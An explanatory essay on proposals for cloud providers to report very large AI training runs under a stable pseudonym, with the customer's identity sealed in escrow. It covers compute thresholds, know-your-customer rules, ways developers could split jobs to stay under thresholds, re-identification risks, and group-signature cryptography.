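# Pseudonymous reporting of AI compute use, with customer identity held in escrow

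## What cloud providers are asked to report, and why names are disputed

Pseudonymous compute reporting is a proposed way for governments to monitor the largest AI projects without learning, by default, whose they are. A company that rents out computing power (a provider) would tell a regulator that a customer is training a very large model and give the size and dates of the job. The report would replace the customer's name with a code that stays the same across reports. Someone other than the regulator would hold the name under seal, an arrangement known as identity escrow, and release it only through legal process or when a predefined condition is met.

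No government is known to run such a system. So far, researchers and officials have proposed simpler systems for AI, in which the provider checks who the customer is and, in some or all cases, hands over the name. Pseudonymous reporting is a response to those proposals.

### Compute, and why regulators count it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS with a capital S, which means operations per second and measures how fast a machine works. A training run is the continuous job in which a model learns from data its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour.

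Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and the bill makes the cloud company a useful witness. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. Roughly,

$$C = N \cdot t \cdot p \cdot u$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time in seconds, $p$ the peak speed of one chip and $u$ the share of that peak which the job really achieves. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, working at 40%. Together they do $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, so they pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 29 days and would need more than nine months to pass $10^{26}$.

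The provider knows $N$ and $t$ from its own invoices and $p$ from the data sheet. It has to estimate $u$, and it usually cannot see what the chips are doing, because cloud contracts require confidentiality and some services make it technically impossible to look. Egan and Heim also note that total usage could be two to four times the compute of the training run, since developers experiment along the way, so a provider's figure is a loose upper estimate. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to report it, so Egan and Heim would like such companies to keep the same records on themselves.

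Regulators count operations because more compute has generally meant more capable models, and because compute can be measured early, before there is a finished model to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a figure that the compute behind leading models has grown about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. They call compute an indirect proxy for risk, which seems right. Better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a given capability needs, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Egan and Heim concede that some small specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and would fall below any sensible threshold. A large run gives an official a reason to ask questions but is not evidence of wrongdoing, which is a good part of why customers object to having their names attached to it.

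The identity check comes from banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to verify who a client is, find out who really owns a client company, watch the account and report suspicious activity. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston \$500,000 and reports rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above \$10,000 in a day, so some clients split their money into smaller transactions across accounts and days, a practice called structuring. A cloud customer could similarly split a big training project into pieces that each stay under the threshold, or spread it over several clouds.

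### Some vocabulary from cryptography

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the input. But hashing protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. Someone who has the plain hash of a company's name can hash every name in a trade register and look for the match.

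In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can open it. A provider could encrypt a customer's name this way, so that the regulator receives the name with the report but cannot read it.

A digital signature uses the key pair in reverse. The owner signs a text with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner approved that exact text. The check fails if even one character has been changed.

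A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. A customer could use one to prove that its total compute use for the year is below $10^{26}$ FLOP without disclosing the total. The proof doesn't establish that the underlying figures are accurate, so someone trustworthy has to sign them first.

The design depends on the difference between anonymous and pseudonymous reports. Suppose a regulator receives three anonymous reports of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP each. It cannot tell whether one customer ran all three jobs or three customers ran one each. If all three reports carry the same pseudonym, the regulator can add them up to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP without learning the customer's name. However, several reports linked by a pseudonym give an observer more information for guessing who the customer is than a single anonymous report does.

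### Reporting by name

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to run KYC checks on any customer who crosses a compute threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and expected it to cover only a handful of models. The provider would track each customer's total use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check. They expected few borderline cases because most customers either use far less than the threshold or plan from the start to exceed it. Orders large enough to exceed it also tend to go through a sales team, so the provider has usually met the customer.

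The check Egan and Heim propose would cover the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, board members and tax number. For key staff and every beneficial owner (the people who ultimately control or own the company), it would also cover date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Most of this would stay in the provider's files. The government would receive reports only on customers that match a "high-risk" profile, which covers those on sanctions or export-control lists, those with strong ties to a country of concern, those whose funding is unclear, and those requesting much more compute than leading models typically use. The last criterion fits oddly with the others, because a respectable laboratory would be reported simply for being the first to request that much compute.

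Egan and Heim want to protect the privacy of the customer's code and data, which the provider never needs to open, but they do not try to hide who the customer is.

The closest thing to a legal version is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on 29 January 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that also runs export controls. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account. Providers would also have had to file a report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was renting compute to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Bureau did not set a numerical threshold for "large". It planned to publish the technical conditions later and revise them as the technology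 changed.

Under the draft, the report on a training run would have contained the following about the customer:

- the full legal name, or every name under which the business trades, and the ultimate beneficial owner
- the street address or principal place of business, the place from which the training request came, and for companies the country of incorporation
- the means and source of payment, including card and account numbers, transaction identifiers and cryptocurrency wallets
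- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses that the customer used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit

And about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- how the customer stores and protects the trained model's weights (its learned parameters, which amount to the model itself), and any security or insider incident of the past four years in which someone got unauthorised access to weights or source code

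After hearing from the public, the Bureau left out national identity numbers, which it judged unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The form is otherwise far from pseudonymous. It would have covered only foreign customers, so an American laboratory with only American owners could have trained the largest model in the world on a rented cluster without any report.

The proposal is probably dormant, as no final rule or formal withdrawal has been found. The training report rested on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The general identity checks rested on an older order, 13984 of January 2021. Precision Federal (2026), a guide for government contractors, notes that revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have issued under it. A proposed rule, however, is not binding. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule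 (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce has meanwhile turned to export licensing, with a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Duties on developers

The laws that use compute thresholds put the duty on the developer, not the cloud company. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer (which the Act calls the "provider") must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without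 a full vote of Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues present this flexibility as a model.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and those with revenue over \$500 million have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act also uses $10^{26}$ but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

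In all of these, the developer reports on itself under its own name. That avoids most of the dispute over confidentiality, but a developer that doesn't report, or that counts its operations misleadingly, goes undetected unless someone else is also counting. The cloud provider is the obvious choice because it keeps its own records for billing. It also has less reason than the developer to distort them, though it may not want to lose a very large customer.

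### The case for names and the case against

Governments want provider reports for early warning and for enforcement, and these call for different information.

Egan and Heim hope that reporting would warn officials of sudden advances and show them which organisations are working at the cutting edge. Officials can learn much of this without a name, from the size of a run, its dates, its hardware and some way of telling whether the same customer has come back. A name helps if they then want to contact the customer.

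Enforcement requires names. The US Entity List names organisations that may not receive certain American technology without a licence, and someone has to know who a customer is to check them against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave another reason in the preamble to its proposal. Hostile actors rent servers, do their damage and quickly move to replacements, often through foreign resellers that may keep no identity records, so investigators arrive with legal process and find nothing to collect. A verified name already on file would prevent this. This is a good argument for someone to hold the name, but whether the regulator should hold it from the first day is a separate question.

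Customers worry first about trade secrets. A rival who saw a company's name beside the number of operations, start date and completion date could estimate what the company is spending and when to expect its next model. Egan and Heim predicted "significant industry backlash" against requirements that greatly reduced privacy, and they warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who prize confidentiality might move their business to countries with lighter rules. When the Bureau first asked for comments on identity checks in 2021, some commenters similarly expected foreign customers to leave American clouds if Commerce used its proposed powers to restrict accounts. Some also thought that capable attackers would evade the checks, leaving the burden on honest customers.

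Storing this information would also have created a security risk. Providers would have had to keep identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. The Bureau sensibly wanted those records encrypted and open only to employees with a need to know, but the training reports would also have accumulated at the Commerce Department. A thief who copied those reports would find them very useful for planning to steal a model, because they would list the largest foreign training runs on American clouds, with each customer's address and a description of how it protects its weights.

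Competitive targeting is a live worry because several of the biggest cloud companies build AI models too, and so compete with their own customers. They know those customers' names already, and no reporting scheme changes that. But Egan and Heim also want providers to share information with one another in order to catch split jobs, and they acknowledge that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Political targeting is harder to document, since no provider ever filed a report under the 2024 rule. The structure invites the suspicion all the same. The department that received the names would also have had the power, after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity, to bar a foreign customer from American clouds for up to a year at a time, with extensions. A foreign company that trusted the department's present leadership would still have to think about the next one.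 (There is a legal objection as well, under the Stored Communications Act, which limits what American providers may tell the government about their customers.)

These interests probably deserve less weight for the best-known laboratories than their lawyers would claim. Those laboratories already notify the Commission by name if they place models of that size on the European market, and everyone knows that they train large models. They would mostly be protecting the timing and scale of their training. The case is stronger for a newcomer whose plans nobody has guessed, for a customer whose runs fall below the statutory thresholds but above whatever threshold a cloud rule might set, and for a foreign company that would in effect be reporting to another country's government.

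### A code in place of the name

Pseudonymous reporting treats those uses separately, because a regulator wants the size and dates of every large run but needs the name behind only a few. The provider would still verify its customers, and would send the regulator something like the second half of the Commerce form with a stable code at the top. The entire first half would go under seal, because a card number or a log of internet addresses identifies a customer about as well as a name does.

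Sealing customers' names may not hide who they are, because there may be too few customers above the threshold. If there are ten in the world, an official who knows nothing else has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right, and officials do know other things. They may know, for example, that a company announced a new model three months after a run ended, or that a data centre opened with a particular chip in it. The four-year history of security incidents could also identify certain customers, since the incidents may have been in the news. Sealing the name therefore protects famous customers less than lesser-known ones. A lower threshold would make each customer harder to identify, but it would also bring in many customers whom nobody has a reason to watch, and Egan and Heim chose a high threshold to avoid that burden.

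No law or published proposal has come to light that fully sets out pseudonymous compute reporting with customer identity held in escrow. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Bureau of Industry and Security asked in 2024 whether companies had privacy-enhancing ways to verify identity, and one of the replies could contain a more complete design. Parts of a design do exist. Egan and Heim supply the identity check and the threshold, and they mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest. The Commerce draft supplies the form. It defines "disassociability" as processing data without tying it to individuals or devices more than the system requires, but it also lists the customer's name first among the things to report. Neither document contains a stable code, a sealed name or a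 rule for opening the seal. Those come from digital money, securities surveillance, connected cars and the encryption disputes of the 1990s, and their use for compute is so far an inference from how they have worked there.

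## One report from enrolment to unmasking

Suppose a developer wants to rent 60,000 chips for ninety days to train a large model. Under pseudonymous reporting, four other parties would be involved: a registrar that checks the developer's identity, the cloud providers that rent out the chips, the regulator that receives the providers' reports, and a key holder that can unseal the developer's name. Published work on compute covers only the providers' part in any detail, so the rest of this account is a reconstruction.

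### Enrolment and rental

The customer first shows the registrar the documents that Egan and Heim proposed it show to a cloud company, such as proof of incorporation and a list of its owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help AI regulators, suggests borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a client and the people behind it. So few customers rent at this scale that a registrar could check each one thoroughly. It would need to, since websites already claim to generate convincing fake identity documents with AI, and Heim and colleagues expect that company documents could be faked the same way.

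The registrar then issues a stable pseudonym and a credential, a signed digital file that proves the holder has passed the check. It must give each company only one pseudonym. If a developer enrolled three subsidiaries as unrelated companies, it would hold three pseudonyms, and the regulator could no longer add up the developer's runs.

The customer then takes the credential to a provider. The provider may know the customer's name, as cloud companies do now. If so, it signs an ordinary contract, sends invoices, and leaves the name out of what the regulator can read. Alternatively, the provider sees only the credential, and someone else, perhaps the registrar, passes on the payments.

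If even the provider didn't know who its customer was, the system would hide more from everyone, but that is hard to picture at this scale. The job takes about 130 million chip-hours, so even at a dollar per chip-hour, the provider would be signing a contract worth about $130 million with a customer it couldn't identify. It would also have to stop collecting much of the data it now routinely collects. Heim and colleagues list billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and even the device's language setting.

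American export law also discourages hiding customers' identities from data centres. Under the rule on remote access to advanced chips, a company that exports such chips to a foreign data centre must obtain information about the data centre's identity checks, including whether firms controlled from China or certain other countries own any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, the exporter is presumed to know that the chips are going to a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) instead describes the missing information as a red flag to resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that chose not to know who its customers were would have trouble buying American chips, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted proof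 of ownership that left out the customer's name.

### Metering the job

Once the job starts, the provider measures it. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 to learn what they record. For billing, providers record the type and number of chips and the hours of use, which a customer can hardly falsify. To keep the cluster healthy, they also track power draw and the traffic between machines, and some log how busy each chip's cores and memory are. They do not collect the customer's code, training data or training settings. A provider can therefore report how much computing happened, when and where, and can make a fair guess at the kind of work, but it cannot tell what subject a model is being trained on.

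The guess is based on the job's chip use and network traffic. According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run in 2024 would involve tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little external traffic. The provider could ask the customer to declare its workload and compare the declaration with these signs. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT cluster have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more, and they think even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator.

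A customer can also disguise its training, though this usually slows the training down. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Since then, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, have tried several disguises while recording the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson's monitor detected nearly all of the hidden training in 23.4 hours of recordings.

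The amount is easier to establish than the kind. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach $10^{26}$ operations. That is a generous allowance. At the H100's ordinary peak of 989 trillion operations a second, such a cluster would get there in 57 days and finish with $1.57 \times 10^{26}$. At 40% utilisation, the developer's job comes to

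$$60{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.40 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.85 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The peak speed and the utilisation in this calculation could both be wrong. *H100*, a data sheet from the university computing centre Tübingen ML Cloud, gives a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for this number format. According to a note on the sheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros, and halves without it. A provider that copied the larger figure would report $3.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

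Utilisation also varies considerably. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% on H100s, though on a cluster of only 128, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training stage on newer B300 chips. The 60,000-chip job comes to $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ at the first rate and $0.97 \times 10^{26}$ at the second, which is just below the threshold used in California and New York. The Beam figure also excludes calculations that a chip repeats to save memory (recomputation), so a rule would have to specify whether those count. A regulator should probably publish its own table of peak speeds and decide whether providers measure utilisation or assume a standard rate, because customers near the threshold will otherwise argue for a low rate.

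### Reporting and unsealing

Now suppose the developer splits the job evenly across three clouds. Each provider runs 20,000 chips and counts about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If providers had to report only jobs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, none of them would report this one. The reporting threshold therefore has to be well below the level that concerns the regulator, perhaps $10^{25}$ FLOP, even though this means more paperwork.

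Each provider sends a signed report containing the pseudonym, the FLOP total, the start and end dates, the region and the sealed identity. Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate speed as well as the total, because a developer could also use its clouds one after another. If it rented all 60,000 chips from each provider for a month, each would again count only $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but each would also see a job running fast enough to pass $10^{26}$ in 49 days. Estimating speed helps less when the developer uses the three clouds at the same time, because each provider then sees only a third of the total speed.

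The regulator checks the signatures, finds the same code on all three reports, and adds up their compute figures to get $1.85 \times 10^{26}$. It now knows that somebody has passed the threshold.

Heim and colleagues lean towards a simpler scheme, in which providers would keep most of the records, governments would receive aggregated and anonymised statistics, and a provider might name a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This discloses less than a stream of pseudonymous reports and needs no cryptography. But it works badly for the split job, because no single provider has grounds for suspicion. Heim and colleagues, like Egan and Heim, would have providers share information about such cases, and they expect splitting to be difficult anyway. They argue that each generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need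 more than ten providers to keep each share under a threshold set just above the current generation. That is reassuring for a run of $10^{27}$, but the job here is less than twice the threshold, so splitting it between two clouds would be enough to hide it.

The name stays sealed until somebody obtains authority to see it or the total sets off a trigger. The key holder, which may be one body or several acting together, then receives the sealed identity, checks the grounds for opening it and returns the name. The key holder opens only one report, but the regulator can look up every other report with the same code, so in practice the regulator learns the customer's whole history at once.

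### Dishonest parties and stolen records

| Party | What it knows | What it could do if dishonest | What a hacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Names and owners, and the codes too unless the cryptography hides them | Enrol front companies, give one company several codes, or keep a private list of who has which code | A list of every enrolled developer, perhaps with codes |
| Customer | Everything about its own jobs | Lend out its credential, or split and disguise its jobs | The power to run jobs under its code |
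| Provider | Hardware, hours and site, and the name if it has an ordinary account | Under-report for a good client, or file invented jobs under a rival's code | Usage logs, with names if it keeps them |
| Regulator | Codes, totals, dates and regions | Guess names from public information, or request openings on thin grounds | The reported history of every code |
| Key holder | The names it has opened | Open names without authority, or refuse a valid request | The ability to open every sealed name it can get hold of |

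The arrangement depends on these parties staying separate. If the provider knows the customer's name, an official can seek it from the provider instead, and a subpoena may be quicker than asking the key holder. The seal would still stop curious staff at the regulator, or a thief who copied only the regulator's files, from reading names. But a customer told that nobody could identify it without the key holder would have been misled.

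Keeping the name from the provider closes that route, but the registrar still has to know the name. Heim and colleagues expect governments to have strong incentives to misuse this kind of access. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help with intelligence work, and the US government's use of surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If the registrar, the regulator and the key holder all answered to one ministry, only that ministry's internal policy would keep them separate.

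A provider and its customer might also collude. Heim and colleagues worry most about cases where the provider owns a stake in the developer or is the same firm, because both then profit from faster progress. They suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. In the longer run, they suggest regulating providers like banks, with their operating licences depending on compliance.

A less obvious danger is that a provider that competes with its customer could report an invented job under the customer's code and push the customer over a trigger. Requiring the customer to countersign each report could prevent this, but the customer could then delay a truthful report by refusing to sign. The rule would need a deadline after which the report goes in anyway, with the customer's objection attached.

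### Guessing the name from the report

Even if everyone is honest and nobody is hacked, the regulator may be able to work out who the customer is, because it has each job's size, dates and region and the signature of the provider that ran it. Suppose twenty companies in the world could rent 60,000 chips. Picking out one takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, or four or five facts that each halve the list, and a report contains about that many.

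Sometimes the site alone reveals the customer. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large data centres. Its entry *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) describes a site in Indiana where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, so the 60,000-chip job would use about 7% of it. A report signed by Amazon with "Indiana" in the region field would very likely be about Anthropic, whatever customer code it used.

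Outsiders can learn a lot about AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* explains that its analysts measure cooling equipment on satellite and aerial images, infer how much power a building can use, and check the result against permits and company statements. Epoch AI also logs changes in *AI data centers updates* (2026), where the entry for 31 October 2026 raises the figure for a site called Anthropic Lake Mariner from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents. If reports under some code grew fivefold at about the same time and in the same region, an observer would have a good lead on the customer's identity. The observer could then use Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which presents estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading developers, to check whether the suspected customer had enough chips. A product launch a few months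 later would be further evidence.

These sources have gaps. Epoch AI acknowledges that images may not show who owns or uses a building, and it lists Meta's role at a site in Cedar Rapids as speculative. A customer would also be much harder to identify in a cloud region with many tenants than at New Carlisle. But regulators have information that the public lacks. If the same government also receives developers' notifications by name, an official can match their totals to those in the pseudonymous reports.

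That official might not even think of this as an abuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could use public compute figures to estimate what particular AI developers can do. It also lists leaks of sensitive commercial information as a risk of governing AI through compute. A pseudonymous scheme would need a rule against trying to identify customers outside the unmasking procedure, although it would be hard to enforce against someone who only reasons from the figures. All of this is inferred from public information, because there are no real reports to test it on.

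A stable code raises the stakes of each guess. Suppose a developer's jobs generate eight reports over three years, and an observer has a one-in-five chance of recognising the developer in each. With a fresh code on every report, the observer would on average put a name to 1.6 of them. With one code for all eight, a single success exposes the rest, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

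The observer would then know about jobs the developer never announced, including any model it trained and abandoned, and would recognise its next job as soon as the report came in. The calculation assumes that the eight chances are independent, but they would not be. A developer that always uses an obscure site is hard to recognise each time. On the other hand, several weak clues under one code can add up to a strong one.

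### Coarser fields and new codes

The regulator could ask for less detail. If providers reported totals in ranges a factor of ten wide, each third of the split job would appear as "between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$". The sum could be anything from $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$, so the regulator could not tell whether the customer had passed the threshold. With ranges a factor of two wide, each third might appear as $4$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$, and the sum would lie between $1.2$ and $2.4 \times 10^{26}$, above the threshold. The sum is always uncertain by the same factor as its parts, so rounding creates doubt only about customers within that factor of the threshold. A provider's guess about utilisation can also be off by a factor of two, so rounding that much seems to lose little.

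Dates are harder to obscure without losing useful information. If a report gave only the quarter, it would be harder to match with a launch or a new building, but the regulator could no longer tell one job run on three clouds at once from three smaller jobs run in succession, and would have to ask. Delaying reports by some months would hide the timing better but prevent early warning.

If reports gave the country instead of the state, "Amazon in Indiana" would become "Amazon in the United States", which fits many more customers. But this would make it harder to check the provider. An official who knows which building ran a job can compare the reports with the building's power supply and notice if something is missing.

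The registrar could also replace each customer's code periodically, say every January. Anyone who guessed which customer a code belonged to would then learn at most a year of that customer's reports. But if the developer started its ninety-day job 45 days before the change, each code would cover half the job, about $9.2 \times 10^{25}$, and neither half would reach the threshold. Developers could easily time their jobs this way. The registrar could tell the regulator which new code replaces which old one, but then changing the codes would not protect customers from the regulator. A busy customer would be easy to follow from one code to the next even without the registrar's help, for example if one code stopped using 20,000 chips on each of three clouds on 31 December and another started using the same number on the same clouds the next morning.

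Changing the code between projects would be better, with each code lasting until the job is finished and every provider has reported. The regulator would then lose the developer's long-term record, including any earlier breach, unless the key holder could link old codes in response to an authorised request. That loss seems tolerable if the main purpose is to notice very large runs. A permanent code is better for watching particular developers over the years, but it leaves the customer with less privacy.

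### Runs on a developer's own hardware

Cloud reports would not cover jobs that developers run in their own data centres, and these jobs could run at some of the largest sites in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, with about 946. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so a cloud rule would miss any model that SpaceXAI trains there. It would also miss any model that Meta trains at its Prometheus site, which Epoch AI counts among the recent record holders for computing capacity.

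A cloud rule can cover some jobs at a site but not others. According to Epoch AI (2026), Anthropic was to use Colossus 2 from June 2026. The rule would then cover Anthropic's jobs there but not the site owner's, although both might run on identical chips in the same building.

Heim and colleagues, like Egan and Heim, want the same duties to apply to developers that supply their own compute, and they add direct inspections if necessary. Executive Order 14110 was briefly a partial substitute, because it required owners to report the existence and location of any computing cluster above $10^{20}$ operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100s at full speed, so the owner of a cluster of 60,000 would not have had to report it even before President Trump revoked the order.

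A pseudonym would be of little use at these sites anyway. If Meta reports on a job in a building it owns, its signature identifies the customer. It would be more honest for such companies to report by name and to restrict who may read the reports.

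## Group signatures and identity escrow

The regulator cannot read the sealed identity on a report, so it needs another way to know that the right name is inside. It could trust whoever sealed it, but a better option is a seal that anyone can check by calculation without learning the name. Cryptographers have worked on such seals since 1991.

### A name encrypted to the key holder

In the simplest scheme, the key holder publishes an encryption key $pk$ and keeps the matching private key. Whoever fills in the report encrypts the customer's identity $id$ as

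$$C = \mathrm{Enc}(pk, id; r),$$

where $r$ is a fresh random number. Without $r$, the same name would always give the same ciphertext (the encrypted text). The regulator could then find the name by trial, as with a plain hash.

ElGamal encryption, a standard method, shows what $r$ does. This toy version does all arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Real systems use vastly larger numbers.

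All arithmetic in this example is modulo 23. The key holder picks the private key 6 and publishes $2^6 = 64$, which reduces to 18. Suppose the customer's identity is the number 9. To seal it with $r = 3$, the customer computes $2^3 = 8$ and $9 \times 18^3 = 2$ and sends the pair (8, 2). The key holder raises 8 to its private key and gets 13, which equals $18^3$. It then divides 2 by 13 to recover 9, because $9 \times 13 = 117$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. With $r = 5$, the same identity becomes (9, 4). At realistic sizes, nobody without the private key could tell that the two pairs contain the same identity.

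Nobody can check whether an encrypted identity field contains a true name until the key holder decrypts it. A customer that fills in the field could encrypt a rival's name, the name of a defunct company or random noise. The regulator would file the report as usual and discover the problem only when the field was decrypted, perhaps two years later in the middle of an investigation. If the provider fills in the field from its own records, the regulator depends on the provider's honesty, and some providers own stakes in their customers.

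### Proving that the right name is inside

To close this gap, the registrar can sign a certificate of the customer's identity at enrolment. The customer then encrypts the certified identity under the key holder's public key and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext $C$ contains an identity signed by the registrar. The regulator checks the proof with public keys and learns only that $C$ contains the identity of some enrolled customer. Cryptographers call this verifiable encryption. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the wider arrangement, in which one party withholds its name from another but guarantees that an authorised third party can recover it.

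A person can prove something about a number without disclosing it. For example, suppose the customer's secret is 7 and the registrar has certified the public value $2^7$, which is 13 modulo 23. The customer wants to show that it knows the exponent that gives 13.

1. The customer picks a random number, say 4, and sends $2^4 = 16$.
2. The regulator replies with a random challenge, say 5.
3. The customer answers with $4 - 5 \times 7 = -31$, which is 2 modulo 11. (Exponents work modulo 11 here because the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps.)
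4. The regulator checks that $2^2 \times 13^5$ comes to 16.

The check works because $2^{4 - 5 \times 7} \times (2^7)^5 = 2^4$. A customer that didn't know the 7 could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is one in eleven here and negligible with numbers of realistic size. The regulator learns nothing about the 7, because it could have written the same exchange by itself by choosing the 5 and the 2 first and calculating the 16 from them.

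A proof about a ciphertext runs several such checks side by side, with the same secret in each. In *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025), for example, a new member with the secret number $\alpha$ registers $f = g^{\alpha}$ and encrypts $\hat g^{\alpha}$ to the key holder. The ciphertext has the same ElGamal form as above, $(\hat g^{s},\ \hat g^{\alpha} \hat Z^{s})$, where $\hat Z$ is the key holder's public key and $s$ replaces $r$. The member then proves that $f$ and the ciphertext use the same $\alpha$.

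A customer filing a report has no regulator present to send a challenge, so it computes the challenge itself as a hash of its opening message and the text of the report. It can't predict the hash, so it still can't cheat, and the proof is now valid only for that report. Changing the total would invalidate the proof, as it would any digital signature, and nobody can move a sealed name from an old report to a new one. Kilian and Petrank also recommend including the time and the recipient's name in the signed text, so that nobody can reuse the whole signed report elsewhere.

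The sealed name and the proof together work as a signature on the report:

$$\sigma = (C, \pi), \qquad C = \mathrm{Enc}(pk, id; r),$$

where $\pi$ is the proof. This is a group signature. Anyone can verify that a member of the group signed, and only the key holder can find out which one.

The best-known version comes from 2003, when Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, put more than the name into $C$. It also holds the member's own public key, the registrar's certificate and an ordinary signature on the message. The proof $\pi$ then covers three facts:

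- the registrar's signature on the certificate is valid
- the member's signature on the message is valid
- $C$ is a correct encryption of all of this

When the key holder opens $C$, it therefore finds a statement that the customer signed about this report. The customer would find it hard to disown that statement later.

The proof is only as reliable as the registrar's checks at enrolment. If the registrar certified a shell company, the key holder who opens the seal will learn only the shell company's identity. The proof also can't cover the card numbers and internet addresses that a report would carry under seal, because the registrar never certified them. Those would have to go in an ordinary encrypted field.

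### Six algorithms

Writers on group signatures usually call the registrar the "issuer" and the key holder the "opener". In the terms of compute reporting, a full scheme consists of these algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Registrar and key holder | Each creates a private key and publishes the matching public key |
| Join | Customer and registrar | The customer picks a secret; the registrar checks the customer's documents and certifies it |
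| Sign | Customer | Turns the secret and a report into a signature $\sigma$ |
| Verify | Regulator, or anyone else | Accepts or rejects $\sigma$ using public keys only |
| Open | Key holder | Recovers the identity from $\sigma$, with evidence that it is the right one |
| Judge | A court, the customer or anyone else | Checks the key holder's evidence |

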